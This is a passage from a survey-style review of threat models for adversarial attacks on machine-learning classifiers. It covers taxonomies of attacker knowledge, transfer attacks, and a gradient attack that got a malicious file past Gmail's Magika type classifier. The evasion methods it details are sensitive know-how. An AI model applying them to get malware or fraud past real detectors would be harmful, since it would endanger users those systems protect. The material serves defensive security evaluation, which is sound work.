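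Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs. Only three papers gave a cost in money and none counted human effort, according to the slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023).

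Realism doesn't always mean a weaker attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues point to research in which a flat image of a person made real self-driving cars stop. The cars responded as their makers intended, so an evaluation that counts only misclassifications would have missed the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover every component of a system and to state the attacker's knowledge of each as perfect, limited or zero. They also defend research on protecting systems from attackers with limited knowledge, which some researchers reject because they think it violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

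*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has been influential in research on network intrusion detection, where software watches a network's traffic and warns its administrators of attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, cite it in arguing that most published evasion attacks would not work in practice. Outsiders don't see the detector's output, so they can't learn from queries. They also have to alter real packets so that the changes survive the detector's preprocessing and the traffic stays malicious, whereas many researchers just change the numbers that enter the model. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining on new data weakened gradient-based attacks, even without adversarial training. They consider attacks without queries the most practical, whether these use blind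 changes or a surrogate model trained on similar data.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further and states that real attackers have no white-box access to a network intrusion detector based on machine learning. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade one. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field. The case studies don't support so strong a conclusion, because they concern spam and phishing.

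*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a related doubt about attacks described as "real-world". Most of the cases it examines come from a public list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. In some of them the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, and in others academics attacked a working product without malice, which leaves open who else would have a reason to do so.

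### Why gradient attacks may go unnoticed

The usual reply to this evidence is that defenders see only the attacks they detect. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but an attack enters such a database only if somebody notices and reports it. Their phishing sample has a similar gap. A good adversarial example makes a model confidently wrong, but the sample contains pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page the detector had confidently passed as harmless.

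Even when defenders catch an altered page, they can rarely tell how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They call for forensic methods that could determine this, and acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet".

The cost argument also depends on prices that change. Phishers can blur logos for now, but if detectors learn to read blurred logos, $p_a$ falls for this cheap method and the gradient attack may become the better investment. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of such an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation. An attacker needs to build that tool only once, and the attack becomes cheaper for others once somebody publishes one.

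### Gmail's file-type classifier

An attacker's access can also change abruptly when a company publishes part of its system. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied such a case at Google, where most of them worked, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Running every malware scanner on every Gmail attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type, then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that doesn't look for malicious PDFs.

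Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters. Anyone could download them and mount a white-box attack on this component, although the rest of Gmail's defences remained hidden. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change, and kept to places such as comments, where a change does not stop the file from working. By changing 13 bytes, they got Magika to misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats.

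That figure applies to Magika alone. The researchers tested Gmail as a whole only as a proof of concept, using one malicious PDF they chose because popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise it. They had to remove ".pdf" from its name, since Gmail otherwise appeared to send it to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. Gmail then delivered the altered file to another of their accounts. A victim might have trouble opening a file without an extension, though the operating system Ubuntu 22 still opened it as a PDF.

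To test defences, the researchers assumed a different attacker, which they call black-box. This attacker has Magika's architecture and training code, data similar to Google's and enough computing power to train surrogates. It also knows how each defence works, but lacks the production model's parameters, the exact training set and any secret built into the defence. Retraining the production model from a new random start reduced the success rate of attacks that change ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained more surrogates recovered most of the lost success rate. Changing which bytes the model reads also failed against an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates. At its strongest setting, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, a large drop for a service that handles so many files.

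The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally has ten or more. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this version into Gmail, so the production model now differs from the public one. The defence doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the new parameters or can send Gmail enough queries. Malware authors can also change far more than 50 bytes, because the altered file doesn't have to look convincing to a person.

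Google's response draws on both views of the attacker. The attack deserved attention because real attackers could download the model. The researchers then tested the defence against someone who knew how it worked but lacked the key, the production model's parameters and the exact training set. A survey could easily miss that outsiders had access to the model, because a practitioner describing Gmail's malware scanning as a whole might well have answered that they couldn't see it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues don't report that any criminal used the weakness, and they agree that gradient-based attacks have rarely caused known harm.

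### Inferring the attacker from the attacks

Instead of asking practitioners, a defender could try to learn about attackers from what they do. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by its knowledge, its capability and its objective. Knowledge here means the attacker's own idea of the defender's model. If the model is linear, multiplying each input by a matrix of weights, the attacker works with an estimate $M'$ of that matrix and looks for the change $\alpha$ that solves

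$$\max_{\alpha}\ \lVert M'\alpha\rVert_W^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\alpha\rVert_C\le c$$

The matrix $W$ specifies which outputs the attacker wants to move, while $C$ and $c$ limit the changes the attacker can make. SHERLOC works backwards from a set of observed changes, searching for the knowledge, capability and objective whose best attacks come closest to those changes.

Choi and colleagues prove that for linear models this search has no unique answer. Given any attack and any two of the three characteristics, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. For example, a loan applicant who lies only about income may believe that income matters most, or may be unable to fake anything else. Similarly, a phisher who blurs a logo may know nothing about the detector, or may know it well and see no need for a more sophisticated attack. Simple attacks are therefore weak evidence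 that attackers know little.

Choi and colleagues tested SHERLOC on linear regression, logistic regression and polynomial classifiers, using simulated attackers. The data were synthetic or came from three standard datasets, on the energy use of buildings, breast cancer and handwritten digits. The defender knew the general form of the attacker's problem and had each input both before and after the attack, which a real defender seldom would. SHERLOC usually found attackers that reproduced the observed changes almost perfectly, but these often weren't the true attackers. For linear models, the attacker characteristic that was hardest to recover depended on the number of features. For polynomial classifiers on synthetic data, it was knowledge. With twelve features, SHERLOC scored about 0.5 for knowledge in these tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess,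 and raising the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped. It recovered capability and objective almost completely in the same setting.

A wrong guess about the attacker can still help defence. When Choi and colleagues trained models against the attackers that SHERLOC had inferred, they mostly got 90 to 100% of the improvement they would have got from knowing the attacker's true characteristics. In one test with handwritten digits, SHERLOC recovered almost nothing about the attacker's knowledge, yet training against its guesses still gave 95 to 97% of the improvement. But the improvements were small. In that test, even perfect information about the attacker raised the model's probability for the correct digit by only 0.065.

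## The view that each item of knowledge should be listed and tested separately

Surveys leave much doubt about what real attackers know, and SHERLOC often failed to infer it from the attacks. An evaluator can still list everything an attacker might have and test the system with and without each item, instead of assuming one kind of attacker. A developer can then look up the results for the attackers it expects to face and see which items are worth keeping secret.

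Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, describe an attacker's knowledge with four entries:

$$\theta=(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,w)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $\mathcal X$ the set of features the model looks at, $f$ the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters and the hyperparameters. (The $\theta$ in this formula stands for the whole list, not for the weights.) A hat marks an entry that the attacker has only in approximate form, so $\hat{\mathcal D}$ is data from a similar source. Biggio and Roli name these cases:

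| Case | Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | $(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,w)$ | An attacker with a copy of everything |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,f,\hat w)$ | An attacker who knows the kind of model and trains one on similar data |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,\hat f,\hat w)$ | An attacker who must also guess the kind of model |
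| Zero knowledge | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\hat{\mathcal X},\hat f,\hat w)$ | An attacker who can only send queries |

The last row has four approximations instead of four blanks because, as Biggio and Roli explain, an attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking an animal picture classifier knows that its input is pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals. An attack fails without this kind of knowledge. For example, adding code that never runs will not change the output of a malware detector that classifies programs by what they do when they run.

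Four entries that can each be exact or approximate give $2^4=16$ possible attackers, but the table lists only four. It omits $(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,\hat w)$, the attacker who trained a near copy of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,f,w)$, someone who downloads a published model without its training data. The notation can express both of these, but it is hard to use for an attacker who has the weights and not the learning rate, because $w$ covers both parameters and hyperparameters. A hat also doesn't show how close the approximation is. Biggio and Roli even put one on $f$ when the attacker knows the learning algorithm but finds it too hard to optimise against. The notation has no entry for knowledge of a defence or for computing power.

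### Ordering attackers by what they can find out

Fenaux and Kerschbaum keep the idea of a list but make its entries comparable. Their basic object is the information extraction oracle, a box that takes a query and returns information. It can have a state, such as the number of queries left. One oracle returns the model's weights whatever the query, and another returns the model's scores for the image it receives. The attacker's knowledge is the set of oracles the attacker may use. From the threat models they found in the literature on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum drew four categories:

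| Category | What an attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | The parameters; the exact architecture, or a set of candidates that includes it; the scores for each query, or only the labels |
| Data | The training set; other data from the same distribution; data from elsewhere |
| Training | The original training function with its hyperparameters, or a partial fact about it, such as which loss it uses |
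| Defence | The method and its parameters; the method alone; a set of candidate methods |

Within a category, one oracle dominates another if the attacker can compute the second oracle's answers from the first one's. In symbols, $O_1$ dominates $O_2$ if some efficient algorithm $g$ satisfies

$$g\big(O_1(x)\big)=O_2(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

Among sets of candidates, a smaller set dominates a larger set that contains it, and the exact answer dominates both.

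An attacker who has the weights can read off the model's architecture and compute its scores for any image. Scores in turn reveal labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Labels don't determine scores, since two images with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for "cat" get the same label. Scores and architecture together determine the weights of a linear model, because enough queries give a system of equations that can be solved. For other networks, infinitely many settings of the weights may fit any finite number of answers.

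Many pairs of oracles can't be ranked against each other. For example, an attacker can't work out the scores from the exact architecture, or the architecture from the scores. The same is true of the training set and a separate collection of photographs from the same source. This arrangement is called a partial order, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw one diagram of it for each category. The data diagram contains every combination of the three kinds of data, from none to all three, and one combination ranks above another only if the first includes the second.

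The obvious way to combine the four categories is to count one attacker as knowing at least as much as another only if this is true in every category. Many pairs of attackers then cannot be ranked. For example, of the two "black-box" attackers on the CIFAR-10 network, one had answers to queries and the other had the training set and code. Worst-case testing relies on the guarantee that a defence which holds against a better-informed attacker also holds against a worse-informed one, and this guarantee does not apply to such a pair. An evaluator interested in both attackers has to test the defence against each of them, or against one who has everything that either has.

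The order is an imperfect guide to danger. It considers only exact recovery, but a good approximation may be enough for an evasion attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum themselves note that model stealing can approximate weights that queries can't determine. The order also largely ignores how much computing an attacker needs. The algorithm $g$ can be any that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as the problem grows. That condition can cover both a second of arithmetic and a month of training on a thousand processors.

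Separate diagrams also don't show what an attacker can do with several items together. An attacker with the training set, the complete training function and the random numbers used in training could in principle rerun the training and get the weights, though any one of the three alone would be far from enough.

### The attack game and five attackers on one network

Fenaux and Kerschbaum place the oracles in a game of the kind cryptographers use to define security. The defender trains a model and has a distinguisher, a test that outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as adversarial and 0 for the rest. The distinguisher represents a person looking at the picture or an automatic detector, and researchers usually approximate it with a limit on how far pixels may change.

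The attacker gets the oracles and a version of the distinguisher, which may differ from the one the defender uses. The attacker uses these to make and check candidate images until one passes or the attempts start to repeat. If none passes, the attacker loses. Otherwise the defender checks the image with its own distinguisher. The attacker also loses if the image fails this check. If it passes, it goes to the classifier, and the attacker wins if the classifier gives any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker wanted. The expected success rate, $\xi$, is the average result over many games, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Researchers who describe an attack in this form must state what the attacker knows about the detector as well as about the model.

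As a worked case, they classify the attackers that Mądry and colleagues used to test adversarial training:

| Attacker | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the target itself | Parameters | None | Loss function | None |
| PGD on the target with a different loss | Parameters | None | None | Full |
| PGD on an independently trained copy | Scores and architecture | Training set | Original function | Full |
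| PGD on a copy without adversarial training | Scores and architecture | Training set | Original function | None |
| PGD on a network with another architecture | Possible architectures | Training set | Original function | Full |

Two of these rows amount to a test of a single item, because the attackers who trained a copy with and without adversarial training differ only in the last column. The defended copy lowered the target's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 86.0% for the undefended one. Knowing the defence therefore let an attacker who works through a copy of this network lower accuracy by about 22 more percentage points. Comparing "black-box" with "white-box" results could not have produced that figure.

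The table also shows how hard it is to fill in such a form consistently. It lists the attacker in the top row as having no knowledge of the defence, but according to the accompanying text that attacker has full knowledge. It lists two of the attackers who work through a copy as having the target's scores, though their method doesn't need them. And since adversarial training is part of the training function, nobody can have the original function without knowing the defence. The attacker who trained an undefended copy had the training function without the defence, and the form has no separate category for that among its four.

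### A score that allows for the model's own errors

To keep a classifier's own mistakes from counting as successes, Fenaux and Kerschbaum run the game a second time with ordinary images, which gives the clean error rate $\xi_b$, and report

$$\Upsilon=\xi^2-\xi_b^2$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the attack does worse than sending unaltered images. BIA, a transfer attack published in 2022, made the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 misclassify 95.56% of images. The classifier's error rate on unaltered images was 24.39%, so BIA's score is $0.9556^2-0.2439^2\approx 0.913-0.059=0.854$.

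Squaring doesn't fully remove the effect of the model's own accuracy. Suppose an attack flips half of the images that a classifier gets right, and the images the classifier already gets wrong stay wrong. Against a perfect classifier, the success rate is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. Against a classifier with 20% clean errors, the success rate is 0.6 and the score is $0.36-0.04=0.32$. The attack flips the same share of correctly classified images in both cases, but it scores higher on the worse model. Counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

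### What the survey of attacks supports

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mainly from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20 for quality and relevance. Their comparisons use nine attack methods, some in several variants with different knowledge, and take the success rates from the original papers. On CIFAR-10 classifiers without a defence, the results were:

| Attack | Model | Data | Training | Success rate |
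|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixle | Scores | None | None | 100% |
| SSAH, white-box | Parameters | Same distribution | None | 99.96% |
| AEG, with the training set | Possible architectures | Training set | Loss and optimiser | 92.6% |
| AEG, without it | Exact architecture | Same distribution | Loss and optimiser | 87.0% |
| BIA, with data from elsewhere | Possible architectures | Other data | Training function | 47.2% |

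Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks come close to white-box ones when the attacker has the training data and knows how the model was trained. They also think that this information matters little to an attacker who has the weights, and that lacking data from the training distribution severely weakens a transfer attack. If they are right, the value of each item depends on what else the attacker has.

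They also found that most of the transfer attacks used the defender's training function to train surrogates, but the papers did not state this as an assumption, so a reader might think the attacker had no inside information. Of the seven transfer variants in the comparison, five used the training function, and the other two used its loss and optimiser.

The numbers are weaker than the framework because they come from different papers with different attacks, targets and limits on pixel changes. A difference between two rows may therefore have nothing to do with knowledge. On ImageNet, three transfer attacks with identical entries in every knowledge category had average success rates of 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5%. One could change each colour value by about 10 levels out of 256, another could repaint 1,024 pixels completely, and the third had no stated limit. The 21-point spread between their success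 rates is three times the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best transfer attack and the best white-box attack.

The figure of 47.2% has the same problem. BIA's variant without data from the training distribution attacked a custom network that nobody else had attacked, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the result unreliable. The two AEG variants are easier to compare because they share a method. On the one architecture that both attacked, success was 97.3% with the training set and 87.0% with other data from the same distribution. But the attacker without the training set had better information about the architecture. If that information helped, having the training set raised success by more than the ten-point difference between the variants. Because both items changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

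For defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, they report an average score of 0.167 for AEG, a transfer attack, when it has the training set, against 0.163 and 0.160 for two white-box attacks. These scores are close, but the attacks had different targets. Four of AEG's five targets were trained to resist attack images made on other models, a method called ensemble adversarial training. The fifth used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and AEG scored only 0.030 against it. The white-box attacks were tested on a dozen classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark for defended models.

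None of the 83 papers used any information about a defence, so the survey has no evidence on the fourth category. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that an attacker's knowledge should include access to computing resources, but none of their categories covers these resources, even though most of the transfer attacks in their survey depend on training surrogate models.

### What later lists add

Other researchers have drawn up lists for other purposes. FAIL, DUMB and the taxonomy of Suya and colleagues, for instance, describe how closely an attacker's materials match the target's. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, study attackers who help one another, and describe each of them in seven parts:

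| Part | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Objective | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference and other attacks |
| Role | Owner or provider of data; provider of code; provider, trainer or owner of the model; service provider; client |
| Capability | Follows the normal procedure and only observes, or departs from it |
| Optimisation | Adapts the attack to the model's earlier answers, or doesn't |
| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box, grey-box or white-box, with labels, the top few scores or all scores |
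| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number or unlimited |
| Knowledge of data | No access, or no, partial or full overlap with the training set; with or without the right answers for the data used to evaluate the attack |

Including the attacker's role is useful because it explains how the attacker gets particular knowledge or access. A client can send queries, while a supplier of code could tamper with training without seeing the data. Listing the number of queries separately from the kind of answer also distinguishes a seller with one attempt from a customer with unlimited attempts.

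Other parts of the scheme are coarser than Fenaux and Kerschbaum's. White-box access includes the weights, the training process and its configuration, while grey-box access includes the architecture and training configuration but not the weights. Someone who downloads a model whose maker never published the training settings fits neither definition. The scheme also has no category for attackers whose data comes from a different distribution, because even data with "no overlap" is assumed to come from the same distribution as the training set.

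Duddu and colleagues don't list knowledge of the defence as a separate item because they assume that every attacker has it, as is usual in computer security. They use "adaptive" only for attackers who adjust to the model's responses, and call those who don't know the defence "naïve". Most work on machine learning, including that of Tramèr and colleagues, uses "adaptive" for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. A report that an "adaptive attack" failed could therefore refer to either kind of attack.

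Experiments on distribution inference add to the argument for separate testing by showing that the results of one attack can supply knowledge missing from another. In distribution inference, the attacker tries to learn a general fact about the training data, such as the share of men in a set of celebrity photographs. The attacker trains shadow models on sets with different shares and learns to tell their outputs apart. With shadow models trained independently of the target, the attacker could tell a share of 45% from one of 55% in 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 98% when the attacker built the shadow models by copying the target's answers to queries, and to 99% when the copies also used the target's architecture. On a second set of faces, where the attribute was race, the three figures were 55%, 91.5% and 93%. Copying the target's behaviour improved accuracy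 far more than knowing its architecture, and the small gains from the architecture were within the variation between runs.

Knowledge can also come in degrees. In another of their experiments, an accomplice who had the model's weights reconstructed training records, and a membership inference attacker used these reconstructions to replace part of the data for the shadow models. On one set of images, the share of members the attacker identified at a fixed low rate of false alarms rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions made up half of the data, then fell to 2.1% when they made up three quarters. Duddu and colleagues suspect that errors in the reconstructed records accumulate. A better attack could have ignored the surplus records, so the drop doesn't mean that knowing more can hurt. An evaluator who tested only the largest amount would have underestimated how much the records could help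 an attacker.

The analysis also covers cases where one item makes another unnecessary. An attacker who already has the weights gains nothing from an accomplice who steals a copy of the model, and one who has the whole training set doesn't need help finding out which records are in it.

A list can also leave out a whole source of information, such as the explanations some services give for their predictions. These may show which pixels mattered or how an applicant could have got a loan. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations. It describes an attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, means of getting explanations, auxiliary data and query budget, and by the type of prediction output.

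The explanations matter because some of them contain gradients. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, an attacker copied a network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. The service had kept its parameters secret, so this attacker would count as black-box in many papers. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, a gradient oracle would be a new item ranked below the weights, since anyone with the weights can compute gradients.

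Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker might obtain explanations of a model. The service may return them, the attacker may derive them from ordinary predictions or from a surrogate model, somebody may leak another customer's report, an insider may have them, or the developer may publish a simplified model that explains the original. These sources call for different defences. For example, switching off the service's explanation feature does nothing about reports that have already leaked.

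They also give a formula for testing one item. If $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the auxiliary knowledge and $Q$ the query budget, then the explanation contributes

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q)$$

The same subtraction works for a training set, a learning rate or anything else on the list, provided that the rest stays fixed, but many studies change several things at once. One attack on membership privacy combined explanations with a new way of using multiple queries, and the researchers' tests showed that a version without explanations also improved substantially on older attacks. In a cleaner study, the attacker copied a model with and without its explanations. The explanations added about 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on two easy image sets and 7 to 9 points on two harder ones.

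Government guidance is less detailed. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge "of the learning process and beyond". It separates knowledge from access and includes the stage of attack, which the other lists mostly leave implicit. But it divides knowledge only into white-box, black-box and grey-box, with the inconsistent definitions described earlier. The part on generative AI, which covers chatbots and image generators, has sections on stages, goals and capabilities but none on knowledge.

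### Rating how hard each item is to get

In a list, a stolen set of weights and a few scraped photographs count as equal entries, but Grosse and colleagues and Apruzzese and colleagues want evaluators to consider which of these a real attacker could get. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) combine the two ideas in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They list eleven kinds of access and eight kinds of knowledge, with finer distinctions than most later schemes. For example, an attacker may know which public dataset a developer used but not how the developer processed it before training, or may know the learning algorithm but not its hyperparameters.

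Eight experts then compared the items in pairs, judging which was harder for an attacker to get and by how much. Their rankings agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated the deployed model's file as the hardest to get and the training data as difficult, but data resembling the training data as easy. These are opinions from 2021 about systems in general. When a company publishes its model, as Google did with Magika, anyone can get the file that the experts rated hardest.

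*FRAME* asks the owner of a particular system instead. The owner answers a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and each answer becomes a score from 0 to 1 for a condition the attack needs. The feasibility of attack $a$ starts out as the product of the scores for all its conditions:

$$F(a)=\prod_{f\in M_F(a)}\mathrm{Score}(f)$$

*FRAME* multiplies the scores for an attack's conditions, so three conditions that each score 0.5 give $0.5^3=0.125$, and one impossible condition makes the product zero. It then rescales the result and combines it with published success rates and the likely damage. Multiplying makes sense for conditions an attacker must meet together but is wrong for substitutes, such as the weights and a good surrogate model, so an assessor has to enter the two routes as separate attacks. *FRAME* does this by listing white-box and black-box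 versions separately.

### A threat model for an invented attack

Suppose a resale website uses an image classifier to reject photographs of counterfeit handbags. A seller wants to alter a photograph slightly so the site accepts it. The middle column below describes the attacker the site expects, and the right-hand column lists the changes an evaluator could test one at a time.

| Item | What the seller has | Change to test |
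|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acceptance of a photograph of a fake bag | – |
| Role and write access | An ordinary account; can upload photographs but can't alter the training set | – |
| Permitted change | At most 8 levels out of 255 for each colour value | – |
| Model | The architecture, from the company's blog; no weights | Add the weights |
| Queries | 300 uploads in total, each accepted or rejected | Return a confidence score |
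| Data | 20,000 photographs from the same site, none of them from the training set | Add the training set |
| Training | The loss and the public model the company started from; no learning rate, augmentation or number of epochs | Add the full code and settings |
| Defence | The site compresses each upload by a random amount; the seller knows the range but not the amount | Remove this knowledge |
| Computing | 200 hours on one graphics processor | Allow 2,000 hours |

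The success rate should count only photographs of fake bags that the classifier rejected before the seller altered them. After each change to what the attacker is assumed to know, the evaluator should look for the best attack now available. Rerunning the original attack would make the training set seem worthless only because that attack doesn't use it.

Two options for each of the last six items give $2^6=64$ possible attackers. Testing the expected seller and then changing one item at a time takes only seven evaluations, but it can miss the effect of items that work together. A seller who trains a surrogate uses both the training set and the training settings, and either may add little without the other, so the evaluator should also test them as a pair. The evaluator should then test the pair with the weights added, because a seller who can compute gradients on the real classifier may not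 need a surrogate.

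## How much knowing the training data adds

The handbag seller has 20,000 photographs from the resale site, but none from the classifier's training set. How much the training set would add depends on how similar the seller's own data is to it, and on the type of attack. An attacker may have the exact training set, part of it, other data from the same distribution (here, more photographs from the same site), data for the same task from another source (photographs from a rival site), or no data at all. In evasion, attackers use data mainly to train a surrogate, while in poisoning they may need it to predict how the poison will affect the target's training.

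### Evasion with the training set or part of it

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, the long version of a conference paper, describe attackers with a model they call FAIL, after its four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Features | Which of the attributes used by the model the attacker knows |
| Algorithm | The learning algorithm the attacker uses to imitate the target |
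| Instances | The labelled training examples the attacker has |
| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change |

They varied one dimension at a time. For evasion they used JSMA, an attack that changes the pixels that do most to push a classifier towards a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The target was a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy, and they made 100 attacks in each setting. These are the results for instances:

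| Attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 80% | 80% |
| Has 70% of the training set (35,000 digits) | 93% | 18% |
| Has 80% of it plus other digits (45,000 in all) | 90% | 18% |
| Has 80% of it plus other digits (50,000 in all) | 96% | 19% |

The experiment by Suciu and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that success falls sharply when the attacker has fewer of the target's training examples. The white-box attacker did equally well on its own model and the target, apparently because they were the same model. The other attackers lacked the target's weights as well as some of its data, so they had to train surrogates. Among them, having 35,000 or 50,000 digits made almost no difference. The experiment didn't include an attacker who has the whole training set but trains a separate copy, which would have separated the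 effect of the data from that of the weights.

Two comparisons described earlier come closer to isolating the effect of knowing the exact training set. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey, knowing it added at least ten percentage points over having similar data, and in the 2022 tests of surrogates on CIFAR-10 it added far more. The benefit therefore varies widely, partly because the alternatives differ in quality.

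The middle column of the table matters to an attacker who can't query the target and so can test images only on the surrogate. That attacker would have expected more than 90% of the images to work on the target, but fewer than 20% did.

Hiding features reduced success more than hiding examples. When the attacker couldn't see the outer border of the images, only 3% of attacks worked in a test where the border made up 32% of the pixels, and 7% in a test where it made up 62%. Security companies keep some of their malware detectors' features secret, though the developer of an image classifier can hardly do the same with pixels.

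### Evasion with data from another source

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the models of large technology companies with transfer attacks, but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they built a test bed called DUMB, which varies the dataset's source, the model's architecture and the balance between classes.

It has three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 per set. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. This produced 24 models per task, or 72 in total, and each served as a surrogate against every model for the same task. Seven of the attacks were mathematical, such as PGD,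 and six were simple alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. The paper's text lists these 13 attacks and reports 12,960 tests, although its abstract mentions 14 attacks.

Since the attacker can match the target or not on each of three dimensions, there are eight cases:

| | Same architecture, same balance | Same architecture, other balance | Other architecture, same balance | Other architecture, other balance |
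|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the same search engine | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
| Images from the other search engine | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 |

Attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target's. The mathematical attacks worked best in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures matched, and Alecci and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful in the other cases. One likely reason is that the researchers fine-tuned existing networks. Two models with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights, so they would have had much in common whatever images they were later trained on.

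The effect of the image source is harder to determine. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction, using models trained at a 20/80 balance. For cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates almost coincided. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models had higher success rates, but those models were also less accurate. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison can't show how much a mismatch reduces an attack's success. The results for TIFGSM, an attack designed to transfer between models, are better evidence. On men and women, it fooled the target almost every time in four of the eight cases. These were probably the four in which the surrogate and target had the same architecture. If so, two of them used images from a different search engine from the target's, and the mismatch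 barely reduced the attack's success.

The class balance of the target's training set mattered a great deal. When that set had four times as many women as men, attackers could easily make the target classify a man as a woman, whatever the balance of the surrogate's training set, but the reverse was very hard. An attacker might therefore gain more from knowing which class is rare than from having the images.

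The simple alterations represent an attacker with no data and no surrogate. Out of 336 pairings per task, they beat the mathematical attacks in 79 for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. Most of these wins came when the surrogate had a different architecture. An attacker with the right data but the wrong architecture can therefore do worse than one who makes a simple alteration, such as drawing a black square. However, the permitted changes were large. Some of the mathematical attacks could alter a colour value by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the limit in the CIFAR-10 example, and results for smaller changes may differ.

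*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with adversarially trained targets, using 240 models and about 130,000 evaluations. In 20.5% of the evaluations, adversarial training made the target easier to attack. With equal numbers of tests for each source, attacks built on images from the search engine that supplied the target's training data accounted for 51.9% of these failures, and attacks built on the other engine's images accounted for 48.1%, so the source of the attacker's data again made little difference. The exception was again the task with men and women, where adversarial training reduced the success of strong attacks much less when the sources differed.

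A later study gives exact success rates, but they are easy to misread. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors of faked faces with three methods, and report these averages:

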